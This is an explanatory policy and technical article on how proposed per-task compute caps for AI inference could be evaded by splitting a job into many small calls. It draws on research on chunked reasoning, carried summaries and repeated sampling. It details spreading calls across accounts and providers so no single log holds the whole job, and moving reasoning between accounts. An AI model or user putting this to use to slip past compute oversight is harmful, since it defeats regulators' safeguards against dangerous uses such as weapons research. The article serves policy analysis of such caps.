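# Splitting AI work into many small calls to stay under per-task compute caps

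## What a per-task compute cap is and how splitting gets round it

A per-task compute cap limits the computing power that an AI model may use on a single job. The cap can prohibit jobs above the limit, or it can trigger legal duties for them, such as reporting the job or identifying the customer. A user can get round the cap by splitting one large job into many requests, keeping each request under the cap, and combining the answers. Splitting a job to stay below a legal threshold is called structuring, a term from cash-reporting law.

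As of December 2026, the compute thresholds in law apply to training models. A per-task cap is still only an idea, though several published proposals come close to it. The evidence on how well splitting would work therefore comes mostly from experiments that engineers ran for other reasons, and from older fields where lawmakers have faced the same tactic.

### Tokens, calls and operations

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Inference means running the trained model, and inference compute is the computation this requires. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies that run models for customers measure usage in tokens. A call is one request to the model and its response. Customers make calls through an account, which usually links the calls to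 a name, a means of payment and a usage record. "Provider" here means either a company that runs models for customers or one that rents customers the computers to run models themselves.

Larger jobs go through an orchestrator, the software that divides a task, sends out the calls and combines the answers. A model does not by itself retain information between calls, so the orchestrator has to pass along the carried state, which is whatever text the next call needs, such as notes, partial results or a summary of what has failed so far.

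A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, because each active parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition. This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Active parameters are the ones used for a given token, and many models send each token through only part of the network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). It therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, or about 10^16 for a million tokens. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters, needs about 7 billion per token.

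A cap written in tokens would therefore count a token from a small model the same as one from a very large model. Counting operations would be fairer, but customers see tokens on their bills, and a provider may not disclose N.

### Why anyone would limit the running of a model

Governments that regulate AI by compute have focused on training compute, on the theory that training determines what a model can do. Reasoning models weakened that theory because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and up to a point, longer chains of steps produce better answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that a model trained with less compute than a legal threshold can make up the difference with more inference compute, the compute used to run it. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7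 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and performs like a model trained with nearly 10^27.

Nobody could afford that on every request, but Ord argued that nobody would need to. Someone who cares about a few important tasks could raise inference compute 100,000-fold on those alone and get the work of a higher tier of model. The version Ord revised that October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), adds the case that worries people most, in which a thief with stolen model weights wants information towards a chemical or biological weapon and so needs very good answers to a small number of questions. Such a job would barely change a company's total usage. If one task in a million gets 100,000 times the normal compute, the total rises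 by a tenth. This is the best argument for counting inference compute by task rather than in total, if it is to be counted at all.

Ord also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that current techniques often reach plateaus where more compute no longer improves results. A model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times the compute, might waste most of it. But he did not expect the plateaus to remain fixed. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

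Newer data mostly supports the caveat. In work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ruiloba Portilla collected benchmark scores and the number of tokens used to reach them, and found diminishing returns in every release period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. To reach the same score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to make up for one order of magnitude less training, which is the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. (The two token counts imply a somewhat smaller increase, about 14-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.) The two estimates therefore agree fairly well on how much inference is needed to replace training, but it is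 unclear how far this substitution can go. The token budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, and some of the flattening may come from the tests, since no score can exceed 100%.

If returns plateau at two million tokens, a cap of one million makes little difference to the user, and there is hardly any reason to split the job. The cap matters only for jobs that still benefit from more compute at around a hundred million tokens. Ord expects those to be tasks with many steps, or with answers that a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. A job with many checkable steps also sounds easy to split, which is a problem for a regulator.

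Ord did not recommend limiting inference compute. He argued that a training threshold identifies dangerous models, whereas a threshold that includes inference would depend on how someone uses the model, which is harder to govern. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, however, would limit the compute for running models as well as for training them.

### Declaring a budget for each call

The closest proposal to a per-task rule in the recent technical literature is a disclosure duty. Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same weakness in training thresholds. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi wants providers to declare the largest reasoning budget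 a customer can configure for one call, and to back the declaration with signed technical specifications and audit-grade logs. Evaluators would then test the model for dangerous capabilities at that maximum instead of at a lower default. For high-risk applications, providers would also log the full reasoning and show the logs to auditors on request.

This is a sensible guide to testing, because a safety test at a low budget is weak evidence about a model that customers later run at a high one. But the declared figure is almost useless as a measure of how much compute goes into a job because, as the poster itself states, one task for an AI agent can take hundreds of calls, each with its own extended reasoning.

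If each call may use at most B tokens and a job makes n calls, the job may use up to n × B tokens. The declaration sets B but not n. Suppose two services both declare 50,000 tokens per call, but one answers a question in a single call while the other runs an agent through 2,000 calls and uses 100 million tokens. Agents ordinarily work this way, so a legal cap that counted each call separately would miss most large jobs even if nobody were trying to evade it.

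Caparelli Piochi also writes that aggregate inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. That is plausible for all of a popular model's use over its lifetime, but it cannot be true of one task with hundreds of calls. Even a model with a trillion active parameters processing 100 million tokens performs about 2 × 10^20 operations, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. A per-task cap would be many orders of magnitude below the training thresholds, so its value could not be taken from them.

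### What the law counts at the end of 2026

The compute thresholds now in force apply to training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) tabulates the European rule, the revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and lists all three as "silent" on inference.

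Inference does count towards the European threshold when a developer uses it to produce training material for a new model, but not when the output goes to a customer. Ord points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also requires developers to account for inference compute. This helps in assessing a model's risks, but it doesn't limit how much compute a customer may use on a job.

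*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a 4 December comparison of three serious frontier-AI bills before Congress, mentions no limit on the compute used for a single task. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), before Trahan's revision, defined a frontier model by training compute above 10^26 operations (printed as "10✖26"). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted towards the total, but running the model did not. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. The text's definition of a "substantial modification" included a significant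 change in how a company deploys a model, if the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A service that suddenly used a thousand times more compute on each request might qualify, but the duties would still have fallen on the developer, for the model as a whole.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier labs. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, make companies keep to limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, and this arguably includes the inference compute that a lab's own AI agents use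 for research. It would be a stretch to include the compute used for an outside customer's job.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do and does not use compute at all, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The definition covers a "system combining models" as well as a single model, so it could apply to an orchestrator and the models it calls, though still no one would be counting the tokens they use.

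Outside Congress, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload, including inference for customers, in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour). It would limit a company's research into new capabilities, which drops from 66% of compute to 20% in the worked example, while serving customers takes up 51%. This log would contain much of the data needed to count compute per task, but somebody would still have to decide which entries belong to the same task.

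### A cap of one million tokens and a job of one hundred million

Suppose a law caps each task at 1 million tokens, and a user has a job that needs 100 million. On gpt-oss-120b, the whole job takes about 10^18 operations, one ten-millionth of the European training threshold. If splitting wasted no tokens, the user could divide the job into 100 pieces of 1 million tokens each. In practice it would take more than 100, because each piece has to begin by reading the state carried over from earlier work.

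Suppose the cap is C tokens, the job needs W tokens of new work, and each piece must also include s tokens of carried state. Each piece then has room for C − s tokens of new work, so the user needs W / (C − s) pieces. With a cap of 1 million tokens, a job of 100 million and a carried state of 200,000, that means 125 pieces and 125 million tokens in all. The extra 25% is the overhead, the compute that splitting adds compared with doing the task in one piece. In this simple model the overhead equals s / (C − s), so it rises steeply as the carried state approaches the cap. With 900,000 tokens of carried state, the user needs 1,000 pieces and a billion tokens, ten times the original job. A low cap can therefore make splitting use much more compute even when it fails to prevent it, provided the work depends on a lot of earlier text.

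Recovery is the success rate of the split task divided by the success rate of the same task without a cap. If the uncapped task succeeds 60% of the time and the split version 45%, recovery is 0.75. Reporting recovery without the success rate of a single piece and the overhead can mislead. If a single piece of 1 million tokens already succeeds 20% of the time, a third of the uncapped success rate was available without splitting. And someone who can use ten times the tokens may reach a recovery that isn't possible with only as many tokens as the uncapped task uses.

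Where the user sends the pieces affects how hard they are to add up. If every call goes through one account, the provider has all 100 million tokens in one log, under one customer's name. The provider still has to work out which calls belong to the job, since the customer may also use that account to run a help desk.

If an ideal split is spread over 100 accounts at the same provider, each account shows 1 million tokens. The provider still holds all the records but has to work out that the accounts serve one person. Ansari lists such queries, sent by one actor under many identities, among the threats that users pose. Identity checks also suit inference less well than training. A training customer is typically large, identifiable and committed to a long run, whereas inference involves a large number of small requests, many of them written by programs.

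If a user spreads the calls across several providers, no company has the whole log. The hardware is little obstacle to this, since training works best with the chips in one place, as Ord notes, while inference spreads easily between locations. A provider that only rents out machines, on which the user runs a downloadable model, may see hours of chip time but no calls. To get a complete total, competitors would have to pool records about their customers, and Ansari warns that monitoring single queries intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Using several providers may have drawbacks for the user too. Unless they all offer the same model, some pieces go to a weaker one, and the state carried between calls has to be usable with all of them.

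## One long chain of reasoning cut into short calls

A language model can easily stop partway through a chain of reasoning and resume in a new call, even though each step builds on earlier ones. The model writes one token at a time and picks each one from probabilities that depend only on the text so far. If a call stops after 10,000 tokens, and the next call starts with the question and those same 10,000 tokens, the probabilities for the next token are the same as they would have been without the break. Splitting therefore doesn't reduce accuracy as long as every call gets all the earlier text, but each call has to read that text again.

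### What re-reading costs

Suppose a model writes L tokens of reasoning in n equal calls, so that each call writes L/n tokens. The first call has nothing to re-read. The second re-reads L/n tokens, the third 2L/n, and the last (n − 1)L/n. Together they re-read

L/n × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = L(n − 1)/2 tokens.

Splitting 100,000 tokens of reasoning into ten calls adds 450,000 tokens of re-reading, and splitting it into a hundred adds 4.95 million. If the orchestrator carries over only m tokens each time, re-reading across n calls falls to (n − 1)m tokens. The table compares the two approaches for ten calls, leaving out the question itself, which every call also has to read.

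| Method | Tokens re-read | Total tokens | Largest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ten calls, all earlier text carried | 450,000 | 550,000 | 100,000 |
| Ten calls, 1,000 tokens carried | 9,000 | 109,000 | 11,000 |

Carrying all the text takes 5.5 times as many tokens as the original job, while carrying 1,000 tokens takes 9% more than the original. The last column matters most for a cap. When the orchestrator carries all the text, the tenth call reads 90,000 tokens and writes 10,000, so it is as large as the job the user wanted to split. If the cap counts tokens read as well as tokens written, splitting this way doesn't help the user stay under it, because the final call always contains the whole chain. If the cap counts only tokens written, each of the ten calls counts as 10,000 and the user still gets the full result. No existing rule specifies which tokens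 would count.

Caching can avoid most of the repeated computation. As a model reads, it computes intermediate values for every token and stores them in a key-value cache. A provider can keep those values for a while and, if the next call begins with exactly the same text, load them instead of computing them again. The ten calls then need little more computation than the uncut chain did. The cached tokens still appear in usage records. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, earlier reasoning read from the cache counts as input tokens in the customer's usage figures. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, shows a usage record that lists cached tokens separately.

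A cap on all tokens read would stop a user from carrying the full text from call to call, but a cap on computation actually performed might not, because reading cached text takes very little computation. This is a drawback of counting operations instead of tokens. However, one provider's cached values can't be used at another, so if a user moves the chain to a new provider, the full text has to be processed again and all of that computation counts toward the cap.

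### Reasoning in fixed chunks

If reading counts toward the cap, the user has to keep the text carried between calls short, so splitting the reasoning depends on how much of its earlier work a model can do without. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Markovian Thinker* with a method called Delethink, which deletes most of the reasoning at fixed intervals. A Markovian process is one whose next step depends only on its present state. The model first writes up to about 8,000 tokens. If it hasn't finished, a new call starts with the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 or so tokens word for word. That leaves room for about 4,000 new tokens before the next cut. Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the model never has more than about 8,000 of them in view at once, besides the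 question.

The team trained R1-Distill, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. They trained one copy in chunks and another with 24,000 unbroken tokens. The chunked copy scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, and on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament. It matched or slightly beat the unbroken copy on science questions and programming, which neither copy had trained on. A third copy, trained with 8,000 tokens and no continuation, scored 5.5% below the chunked copy, so the later chunks did improve the results. Recovery here is at least 1, but this compares two separately trained models, whereas a user facing a cap would be splitting the work of one.

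The chunked model also kept improving when the team ran it past its training length, up to 128,000 tokens, while the unbroken model levelled off near 24,000. This comparison is somewhat biased towards splitting, because the unbroken model was working outside its training range and a model trained for longer reasoning might not level off there. With 150 more training steps and up to 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens, the chunked model solved 49% of the 2024 AIME problems, using 36,000 tokens on average. Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the resources to train an unbroken model at that length, so recovery there is unknown.

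Customers of an AI service usually cannot retrain the model, so the tests without any training are more relevant to a cap. The same team ran two larger open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, in chunks without further training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3 matched or exceeded its scores from unbroken reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its own. On the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the majority answer from repeated runs was counted, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 in chunks and 159 unbroken, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way. Scores were lower with chunks of 8,000 tokens. Existing models can evidently already reason in chunks, provided the chunks are not too small.

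Splitting a long chain of reasoning into chunks makes the model process more tokens but can reduce the number of operations. A full 24,000-token run in five chunks re-reads 16,000 tokens, so it handles 67% more tokens than an unbroken run. But a model relates every new token to all the text in view, and in an unbroken chain that text keeps growing, so this part of the work rises with the square of the length rather than in proportion to it, as it does with chunks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, chunking needed slightly more operations up to about 30,000 tokens and fewer after that. At a million tokens it needed a seventeenth as many. The team estimated that training with answers of roughly 95,000 tokens would take 27 H100-months unbroken (one H100-month is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a month) and 7 in chunks. In a larger model, the work that doesn't depend on length makes up more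 of the total, so chunking should start to save operations only at greater lengths. Even so, a regulator cannot assume that overhead will discourage splitting, because splitting very long reasoning may reduce the total compute.

All of these runs would fit in a single call under the earlier example cap of a million tokens. They measure the ratio of the whole job to one piece, which was 3 to 1 in the main experiment and 12 to 1 in the longest training run. A job of 100 million tokens under that cap would need a ratio of at least 100 to 1.

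### What a short carried state loses

The best amount of text to carry from one chunk to the next varies by model. With 8,000-token chunks and a total budget of about 44,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues varied the carried text from 1,000 to 7,000 tokens. The R1-Distill models scored about the same throughout. Qwen3 scored higher when more text was carried on the mathematics and programming tests, where its reasoning ran longest. Carrying 1,000 tokens takes 6 chunks and 5,000 tokens of re-reading. Carrying 7,000 leaves room for only 1,000 new tokens in each chunk after the first, so it takes 37 chunks and 252,000 tokens of re-reading.

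Very small chunks failed differently. With 2,000-token chunks, the R1-Distill models kept reasoning and almost never finished within their budget. Their scores mostly stayed well below those from unbroken reasoning.

The team chose crosswords as a task that might defeat the method, because a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. On 7 × 7 puzzles, the chunked models did about as well as the unbroken ones. On 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse, because the model can lose words it found early unless it happens to write them down again near a cut. Some puzzles are so easy to describe at any point that an orchestrator can give each step its own call. Competition mathematics also suits short states, since a half-solved problem can often be reduced to a few equations. A large software project or a search through hundreds of documents is probably more like the 14 × 14 crossword.

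Instead of keeping the last few thousand tokens word for word, a model can carry forward a summary. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model decides when to stop and write a summary, and the next round sees only the question and that summary. The training examples used segments of up to 6,000 tokens and summaries of up to 1,000. The team then rewarded correct final answers, which also reinforced the earlier summaries that helped produce them. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50.9%, compared with 38.8% for the same starting model trained on unbroken reasoning. It also wrote more, averaging 23,400 tokens instead of 18,300. A 4-billion-parameter model gained less, scoring 52.3% compared with 50.3%. Neither model lost accuracy by reasoning in pieces, but these results don't establish that large models reason better that way.

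The timing of the cuts mattered a little. The smaller model's AIME score fell by 2.5 points when Yan and colleagues forced it to stop after exactly 5,000 tokens, and by 3.0 points when they stopped it at random places. A legal cap needn't cause that loss, because it sets only a maximum, and an orchestrator can let the model stop earlier at a convenient place.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) is less encouraging about summaries. The researchers trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and compress each one into a short note. In the training data, a block averaged about 1,150 tokens and its note 194. Normally this all happens within one call. The model can no longer see the old block, but it keeps the note's key-value cache, which it computed while the block was still visible. The researchers also tested the models with this cache deleted and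 recomputed from the note's text alone, which is close to what happens when an orchestrator pastes a summary into a new call. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The text of the notes was the same, so the original cache must have held information that the text did not.

If the single call counts as the uncapped version, recovery is 0.77. That figure is probably too low for splitting in general, because the 8-billion-parameter model had learned to rely on its cache and had never been trained to restart from text. Yan and colleagues trained for that and saw no such loss. For a user with an untrained model and a quickly written summary, though, the *MEMENTO* result may be a better guide than theirs. When Kontonis and colleagues had a strong model write notes for the training data, only 28% passed their quality check at first, because the notes tended to leave out formulas or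 intermediate values. After feedback and revision, 92% passed.

*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in models that fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In one comparison, models that kept the full text scored 62.2 and models that kept only a short piece of text at each boundary scored 45.7, a recovery of about 0.73. In another, the scores were 19.8 and 17.4, a recovery of about 0.88. Carrying learned vectors instead of words raised the short-state scores to 48.9 and 20.4, which fits the *MEMENTO* finding that words can carry only limited information. Ordinary customers of a text service can carry only words from one call to the next.

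Engineers have tried passing more information from one call to the next. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026), each call gets the original problem and its documents, a page of running notes, any files that earlier calls produced, a short handoff summary and sometimes an excerpt of recent work. The orchestrator also keeps the full record of earlier calls, so a later call can recover lost details if the summary is incomplete or contradicts itself, though this takes some extra reading. Context is also lost when several agents hand work to one another.

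*Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a training method that limits the text written in each round to the length used in training and extends the reasoning by adding rounds. Each round therefore resembles those in training, however long the whole task is, and a model trained on short answers can keep making progress over much longer ones. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve this ability to work in short pieces, since long unbroken reasoning is slow and uses a lot of memory. It is therefore likely to improve whether or not anyone enacts a cap.

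### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

The experiments above used open models, whose reasoning anyone running them can copy. Customers of the large commercial services cannot copy it, so they cannot cut a call off at the cap and paste the unfinished reasoning into a new one. OpenAI, for example, does not release the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models. It offers an optional summary, and it can return the reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to send back with a later request. A call may also reach its output limit before the model has written any visible answer, and the customer still pays for the reasoning.

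Anthropic has similar rules. It returns at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning called a signature. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer may lead to a refusal. Requests to Claude models from version 4.6 onwards also can't end with a partly written answer for the model to continue, which rules out the exact resumption described at the start of this section. Instead, the user has to put the earlier text in a message and ask the model to continue from there.

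None of this stops a customer from continuing a job within one account. The customer sends the encrypted blocks back, and Claude can use the full reasoning behind them. On most current Claude models, earlier reasoning stays in context and counts as input, so the amount of re-reading grows as in the first formula unless the customer clears old blocks. Anthropic has tools for that, including one in beta that summarises older parts of a conversation. But all work continued this way stays in one provider's records.

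Moving the blocks to another conversation or account is harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects a block if the customer has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before it. The check was introduced for some new accounts and models, and now applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On those two models, and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. If an unconnected account sends one, Anthropic processes the request without the reasoning, which may make the next response slower and use more tokens. Anthropic's main reason for these restrictions is to stop competitors from copying its models' reasoning. Their effect on splitting is a by-product and varies by model. Opus 5.5, for instance, is not among the models whose blocks work only in linked accounts.

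Switching models can also break the chain. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of several other Claude models, but no other Claude model can read theirs. A user can therefore move a chain from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 and keep the reasoning, but loses it when moving back.

A user who spreads one chain over unconnected accounts or several companies can carry over only visible text, such as the results so far and a list of approaches that failed. Yan and colleagues have some evidence on how this affects performance. They gave their trained model's summaries to the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had started from, which had not learned to work with summaries. It did noticeably worse than the trained model and gained almost nothing more from summaries after the second round. In a separate test, the trained model lost 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME when another model wrote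 its summaries. These are small models, and stronger ones may be better at using another model's notes, but the results suggest that a chain works best when the same model writes and reads the text passed between calls.

Open models avoid this difficulty. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, noted that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. Someone who runs gpt-oss-120b on machines rented from several companies can therefore copy the raw reasoning from one machine to the next and have the same model continue it, limited only by the model's capability.

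## Many independent attempts at the same problem

Repeated sampling needs no state carried between calls. The orchestrator asks a model the same question many times, each time in a fresh call, and then chooses one of the answers. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities, so one attempt may find a solution that another misses. Since no attempt needs the text of another, a user can spread the attempts over many accounts or companies. If all of them run the same model, the results are as good as if every call had gone through one account.

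The overhead is also small. Each call has to read the question again, but a 2,000-token question adds only 0.2% to a million-token attempt.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt solves the problem with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

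If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, p is 0.02, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A user could use a million tokens on each attempt without exceeding the cap in the earlier example. A user who can check each answer as it arrives, and stops at the first correct one, would make about 43 of the 100 attempts on average.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure on a problem doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. This is very nearly true for one model on one problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed a log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation between attempts was about 0.0007.

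Repeated attempts help less when the success rate is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a set 4% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 2%, as before, but after 100 attempts at each problem it will have solved only 49% of the set. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27%, so it would have solved 96% of the problems within ten attempts if they were all equally hard. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

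*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two patterns fit together. On each problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially, as the formula predicts. If p is 0.02, every 34 further attempts halve that chance. In a mixed set, the problems still unsolved are increasingly the very hard ones, so each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the number of attempts by some factor instead of adding a fixed number.

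Someone trying to get around a cap usually has one problem to solve, so the single-problem formula applies, but they rarely know p. A hundred attempts will probably be enough if p is 2% and will almost certainly all fail if p is one in a million. The user may have to pay for many failed attempts before learning which is the case.

The gain from using several companies' models instead of one is limited, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, 175 submitted systems all failed on the same 26 issues.

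### Finding a right answer and recognising it

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.02 of being right, a hundred attempts contain two right answers on average, and the user still has to find one of them. For some tasks, a program can do the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, and unit tests run code to check whether it behaves as it should.

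*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help when an automatic check can identify a success. The test was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to repair real faults in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250 independent attempts, at least one repair passed the tests for 56% of the issues. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code, which takes many calls. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a quarter of the price.

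The 56% is a best case, because the same tests both selected and graded the repairs, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test for it. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same repair for 11.3% of the issues, though leaving those issues out made little difference. More recent studies with realistic checkers found smaller gains. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a study of software agents, reports that 32 attempts per issue with a model as the checker added 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified for the largest model and up to 7.9 for smaller ones. A perfect checker would have added much more. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that parallel attempts followed by self-checking added between 1.1 and 2.4 points for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super on three versions of SWE-bench.

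Even a small error rate in the checker matters when right answers are rare. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the accepted answers. With p = 0.02, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 67%. By Iyengar's formula, success after 100 attempts is then 64% instead of 87%, and it can never exceed 67%. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the limit is 17%. Error rates that high do occur. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

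When no program can check the answers, the simplest method is to take a vote and return the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers are scattered. A right answer that appears 30% of the time wins if no single wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. But if the model tends to make one particular mistake, and gives that wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer will almost always win a vote over several hundred attempts, even though just ten attempts will include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Voting is then worse than making a single attempt, which would be right 30% of the time.

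In Bay and Yearick's log, at least one of 256 attempts was right for 88% of the problems. Voting returned the right answer for only 45%, compared with roughly 27% for single attempts, and stopped improving by about 64 attempts. Brown and colleagues saw the same levelling-off on MATH. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best method of choosing without a checker improved from 40.50% to 41.41%. Asking other models to judge the answers only partly solves this problem. Of the wrong MATH-500 answers that Iyengar examined, a third were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

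### Two and four times the budget of one answer

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the test-time computation (inference compute) used to choose among answers as well as to produce them. In October 2026 they gave five low-priced models 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, office-style work across several apps, and command-line work. Each answer could use up to 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, and up to 393,216 in the other two domains. They compared these budgets with ones two and four times as large.

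With the double budget, a model wrote two answers. In mathematics, a vote decided between them. In programming, the program that passed more of the example tests printed with the problem was selected. With the quadruple budget, the model either wrote three answers and judged them itself, or wrote one, then criticised and revised it. The table shows the average change from a single answer, in percentage points.

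| Domain | Tasks | Double budget | Quadruple, model as judge | Quadruple, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | 100 | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | 160 | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

In programming, the loss came from choosing among the programs. In 500 judging attempts across the five models, 457 of the sets contained a correct program, but the judge's choices led to only 376 correct submissions. The judge often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues used the printed examples to choose from the same programs, 453 submissions were correct, and the models no longer had to use tokens on judging. The selection method mattered much less in mathematics, where judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and a three-way vote gave 182. For the judging figure, the team kept the first answer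 whenever the judge failed to choose.

The figures for the last two domains are weak evidence about repeated sampling, because no model attempted those tasks repeatedly. Actions in an app can't always be undone, so the models drafted several plans and carried out only one. Some models often failed before carrying out any plan, as MiniMax M2.5 did in 159 of 160 workflows. Repeated sampling probably depends on whether the user can start again from a clean copy. Software repair also involves long sequences of actions, but each attempt can use its own copy of the code. If an agent made several attempts at negotiating with a supplier, they would all go to the same supplier.

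Even with extra attempts, these cheaper models also did not match Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems with one answer each. The best result from a cheaper model was 52, with four times the budget. Four times is a small multiple, though, and a user who split a 100-million-token job to fit a million-token cap would have a hundred attempts.

### More attempts or longer ones

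Whether those hundred attempts are as good as one long one depends on how much compute a single attempt needs. The evidence at equal total budgets is mixed. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one solution beat separate attempts at every budget. At 160,000 tokens, refinement scored about 0.49 and separate attempts about 0.45, so the split version's recovery would be 0.92. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate attempts did better in mathematics and coding, mainly because a model given its earlier attempts explores fewer new approaches.

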